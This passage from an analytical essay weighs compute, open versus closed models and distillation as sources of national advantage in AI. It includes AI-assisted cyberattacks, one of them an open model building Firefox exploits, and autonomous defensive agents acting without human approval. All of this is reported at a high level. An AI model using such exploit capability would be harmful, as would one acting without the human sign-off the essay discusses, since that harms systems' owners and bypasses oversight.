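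The defender's task is easier than the table implies if both sides use the same public model. Their discoveries then aren't independent, because copies of one model tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first can remove many of the weaknesses the attacker would have found. An attacker with a newer closed model would still find others.

Organisations also share much of their software, so repairing a flaw in a widely used program can protect everyone who installs the repair. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, had received more than a thousand security fixes in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Organisations therefore don't each have to search shared code for flaws, but each does have to install the repairs, which Haigh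 now advises doing within hours instead of days.

More chips don't remove the need for people to approve defensive actions. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports the argument of Dave Chismon, another NCSC official, that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Chismon points out that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when an attack works, but a defender often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad repair can take down the system it was meant to protect. Somebody therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. If a state has a million defensive agents but only enough staff to approve the work of ten thousand, the other 990,000 can only search and advise.

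Britain is trying to loosen this limit. Its planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find and repair weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC envisions attacking and defending agents working together, without necessarily needing people to intervene. Chismon regards making such actions safe as an unsolved problem, and advises organisations to begin with low-risk jobs such as summarising threat reports. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint project with the NCSC, is more hopeful and lists strengthening systems and detecting threats as work that AI could speed up.

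Attackers hadn't clearly gained an advantage by late 2026. Martin reported in November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws discovered. A month later, The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Three attacks don't establish a trend, but this kind of harm requires only a few successful attacks.

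### Small and middle powers

Few countries have much AI hardware for hire. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing) and that 30 of them offered AI chips. The United States and China had 49 regions with such chips, while the other 28 countries had 52 between them, an average of fewer than two each. The study groups countries into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips suited to inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

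These categories matter less for single-answer uses. A country in the Compute Desert can buy one server and download a model, unless export rules stop it. The count also leaves out machines that governments and firms own for their own use. But for coverage uses, a country with no chips has to send its data abroad or do without.

Small states also have less to cover. A country with 2,000 organisations could test each one weekly for about $17 million a year on the same assumptions, and an assistant for each of 10,000 civil servants would take about 390 GB300s. Within its own borders, a small rich state can match the coverage of a large one, but a large poor state can't. Size matters more in dealings with other countries, because a small state that monitors a large neighbour's traffic has as much to process as a large state would, and the neighbour can employ just as many attackers.

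Cyberattacks that need only a few copies of a model let a small state threaten a much larger one, but they give the same ability to its neighbours and to criminal groups. A small state whose tax, health and banking systems are online may lose more than it gains. It probably also has few security staff, so it depends on other countries to fix the software it uses and on its own people to install the fixes promptly.

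Early access to closed models could help more than extra chips. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Britain can use those months because AISI often tests models before their release and shares its results with the NCSC. A state that lacks this access, or loses it as many did when Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026, gets these abilities only when the weights become public, at the same time as its attackers.

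Efficiency gains will let states with fewer chips run coverage uses too, perhaps one or two years after a state with ten times as many. That delay is acceptable for translation but not for securing a hospital network that is open to attack.

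## Is a better secret model worth more than many copies of a public one?

On AISI's hardest hacking test, one copy of the closed GPT-6 Astra would probably have outperformed a thousand copies of an older model. If most valuable work resembled that test, a state with a better secret model would beat a rival running any number of copies of a public one. The argument from scale depends on public models being close enough to the best for the number of copies to matter.

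### How far public models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between leading and following models in months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leaders reached the follower's current level, from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. Most published figures are backward-looking, because a forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

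The best-known figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that every model to lead the index since then has been American. The best Chinese model on the index in April 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, was open, so the two averages probably differ mostly because they cover different periods.

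Tests of single skills tend to show longer lags between closed and open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags for hacking and for working out furniture assembly from photographs. Tom's Hardware reports a shorter general estimate by Mozilla.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models and the frontier, September 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Mozilla |
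| Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, ECI, since 2023 | 7 months (from 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, dozens of tests, late 2026 | 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |
| Chinese and American models, if distillation becomes harder | up to 9 months | Tom's Hardware |

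The nine months is a guess about the near future. Tom's Hardware published it in late November and gives no calculation behind it.

A lag in months doesn't convert to a gap in ability at a steady rate, because ability rises in jumps when developers release new models. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, the best closed model was six points ahead of it. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost eight points.

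The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's figure, because American developers often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly. Public tests may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a gap almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't tune a model to, as on public ones. Part of that difference may arise because testers often run open models through other companies' servers, where the models may perform worse.

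Other analysts thought in mid-2026 that the gap had almost closed. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in July, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. It pointed to GLM-5.2, which had topped a ranking for agentic coding. An article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, concluded that the models were approaching parity and that compute was therefore the deciding factor. By late November, however, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. It had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the models themselves explain only part of the change.

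SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a pattern that fits these swings. One laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. A single measurement therefore depends a great deal on when in this cycle it is taken. With each generation, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model.

Heim forecast that China would match American models during 2025, but it did not do so on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, China's strongest release that December, scored 146.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 the same month, and its o3 had already scored 147.3 in April. The margins of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 overlap slightly, but on the best estimates China was more than seven months behind. Heim's argument requires only that the models be similar in quality, and whether a lag of that length counts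 as similar depends on what the models are used for.

### When more attempts replace a better model

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis calculated the average cost per task in its tests for several models. Hindustan Times reports $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Claude Fable. One task on Fable therefore costs about as much as 69 attempts by DeepSeek or three by K3.

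If the attempts are independent and a checker always recognises a right answer, the repeated-attempts formula gives the success rate each cheaper model needs to match Fable for the same money.

| Fable succeeds | K3 must succeed | DeepSeek must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 21% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 43% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 64% | 4.3% |

DeepSeek could be a far worse model and still be the better buy for work that a computer can check. A state that ran the open models on its own chips would also avoid paying the seller's profit margin.

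The cheaper model loses this advantage if it has no chance of success, as may have been true of Kimi K3 in the browser tests by CAISI and AISI. But in October, Epoch AI reported that another open model, GLM-5.3, had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The attacks needed one click from the victim. The two results come from different tasks and set-ups, so we can't tell from them whether money explains the different outcomes. Still, the Firefox attacks show that an open model six or seven months behind in hacking can already do some work of this kind when someone pays for it.

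The comparison changes when a person has to check the results. Suppose DeepSeek gets a task right 20 per cent of the time, K3 60 per cent and Fable 80 per cent, and a person spends 15 minutes checking each result, at a cost of $10. The average cost of one correct result is the combined cost of an attempt and its check, divided by the success rate.

| Model | Cost per correct result, free automatic check | Cost per correct result, $10 human check |
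|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $0.20 | $50.20 |
| Kimi K3 | $1.58 | $18.25 |
| Claude Fable | $3.44 | $15.94 |

The cheapest model is by far the best buy when checks are free, but when people do the checking, the most expensive model costs least overall because it wastes the least of their time. On these invented success rates, DeepSeek is the best buy if a check costs less than about 40 cents, K3 if it costs between that and $4.45, and Fable above that. Checking most office work costs more than $4.45, so model quality should matter more to a ministry short of staff than to one short of chips.

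Customers seem to divide their work this way. Mozilla reported that people see open models as "good enough" for many tasks, although they trail in reasoning and complex agent work. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, customers used the top American and Chinese developers' models about equally in May 2026. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled. OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market, because most people who use Claude don't buy it there.

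### Chips also make the better model

This section has so far treated a better model as something a state either has or lacks. But developers need chips to make better models, so a state with a lead in compute can both develop them and run more copies. If so, model quality and number of copies are not really competing advantages.

Most of a developer's research computing goes into experiments, because a new idea often has to be tried at large scale to find out whether it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with little compute, spend much more on experiments than on the final training of their models. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. Qian adds that the shortage of compute leaves researchers in China less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to attract researchers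 from American laboratories.

The way developers divide their compute has also changed. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Post-training is everything after that, and today it consists largely of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together split their compute:

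| Use | Early 2024 | Late 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training | 5% | 55% |
| Everything else | 28% | 38% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and presumably includes serving customers. OpenAI alone used roughly half its compute for inference in 2025, so the estimates don't fit together perfectly.

As post-training grows, making a model becomes more like running one. Each attempt a model makes at a problem during reinforcement learning is inference, the same work the chips do when they answer a customer. A company with spare capacity to run millions of copies can have them attempt problems whose answers can be checked, then train the next model on the results.

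However, a chip used for a secret model can't run a public one at the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Anyone else running public models would have to compete for the rest. When Epoch AI wrote this in May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year, and it named the two companies as the most likely cause. A country's lead in chips can go mostly into a few secret models, leaving less for its hospitals and small firms.

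### What following the leaders is worth

If better models come from compute, it is odd that Chinese developers are only half a year behind. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation.

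The most cited estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. ChinaTalk explains how IFP reached it. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put China about 13 months behind. IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments to estimate that distillation cuts this lag by half, or 6.5 months.

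The figure of 16 is therefore a ratio between developers, not countries. 80,000 Hours probably took its "16 times" figure for the United States and China from this ratio, but no count of national chip stocks produces that number.

80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to having four times as many chips. The numbers fit together if each doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months:

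16 times = 4 doublings, so 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months per doubling

4 times = 2 doublings, so 2 × 3.25 = 6.5 months

By the same rule, a sevenfold ratio would put China about nine months behind without distillation, and a tenfold ratio about 11. If distillation still cut the lag by 6.5 months, only about three or four months would remain, which is shorter than most estimates. The rule assumes that capabilities keep growing at a steady rate. IFP's result matches the observed lag, but that is reassuring only if IFP didn't use the observed lag to choose its figure for distillation.

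Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Epoch AI concluded in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that distillation probably reduces the compute a developer needs severalfold, but not tenfold. The direct evidence is thin and varies with the test. A small DeepSeek model went from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into other models, one with 32 billion active parameters scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, close to R1's 79.8, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9.

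Being second also has benefits besides distillation. Chinese laboratories can copy methods that others have already proved, and buy training data and practice tasks months later for much less. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total. But copying ideas still takes time, because the follower has to run a new training job while the leader moves on. The leaders can copy published Chinese ideas just as easily.

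American developers are trying to stop distillation. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic accused five Chinese firms of collecting more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic claims that its measures have cut the data collected by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning protects less in programming, because customers must still see the code and commands a model produces. IFP's figures imply that China's lag would grow towards 13 months if the defences held completely. A lag of nine months, the figure given by Tom's Hardware, would mean that China had lost about 40 per cent of distillation's benefit.

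Some in China see a different problem with distillation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. The Information reported another motive, which was to avoid angering the White House.

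This also affects countries outside the rivalry. The best open models are mostly Chinese and get part of their quality from American research through distillation, so a Brazilian or Kenyan ministry that runs them benefits from that research too. If the United States cuts off distillation, public models will fall further behind closed ones. The same would happen if developers stopped publishing their weights. Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only as a service, and Meta has changed its mind about open weights more than once.

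### The case for keeping a model secret

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners instead of the public. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Defenders can use a lead of a few months to fix bugs, and an attacker with the only such model could use the same months to break in.

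Secrecy also gives followers less to copy. ChinaTalk considers a case where American laboratories hold each new model back for six more months. Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of new models to copy, so the real gap would probably last and might even widen. The gap between released models would look the same as before.

The strongest reason to value a secret model is that it might help build the next one. Suppose State A's developers are six months ahead of State B's and build a model that doubles the speed of AI research. In the six months before State B has an equally good model, State A makes as much progress as it used to make in twelve. After that, both work at double speed and State B is still six months behind, but the gap in ability is twice as large as it was. Another doubling of speed would double the gap again.

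In a broader version of this argument, Anthropic writes that more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and that models will increasingly do this research themselves. Anthropic thinks it might be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the US government closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit directly from both policies. Epoch AI has less at stake and describes the same mechanism more cautiously. As of April 2026, it thought the speed-up from AI was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

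Individual companies' leads have been short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. This is weak evidence against a lasting national lead because all of those leaders were American.

### A secret model needs chips too

A state that speeds up its research with AI needs chips to run the AI researchers and more chips to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to transform research within a few years, modelled an extreme case in which AI multiplies the pool of research talent a thousandfold, with every AI researcher as good as the best people. In the model, progress becomes only 25 times faster because there is not enough compute for all the experiments. In the example above, if State B built an equally good model but lacked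 the chips to run it at scale, its research would stay near the old pace and fall behind by another month's worth of work every month.

The same limit applies to ordinary work. Suppose State B has a secret model that completes 80 per cent of the tasks it attempts, and State A has a public one that completes 40 per cent but can run ten times as many copies. Provided somebody can check the results, State A completes five times as much:

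State A: 10 × 0.4 = 4

State B: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

State B comes out ahead only if it uses its copies for work the public model can't do at all, and if each such task is worth more than five ordinary ones. Finding a way into an enemy's command network might be worth that much. A state with few chips would do better to download a public model for ordinary work, such as answering tax letters, and save its secret model for tasks that need it.

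Secrecy also has a drawback for a state with plenty of chips. While only a few partners could use Mythos Preview, other American firms could not build it into their work, however many chips the country had. Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important part of the competition, but it concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely.

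Secrets also leak. The AI Futures Project points out that companies learn one another's methods by hiring staff, reading papers and studying released models, which is why the large ones stay within about a year of each other. In its scenario, China also steals finished American models but still fails to close the gap, because it has fewer chips to run them and to develop the next model.
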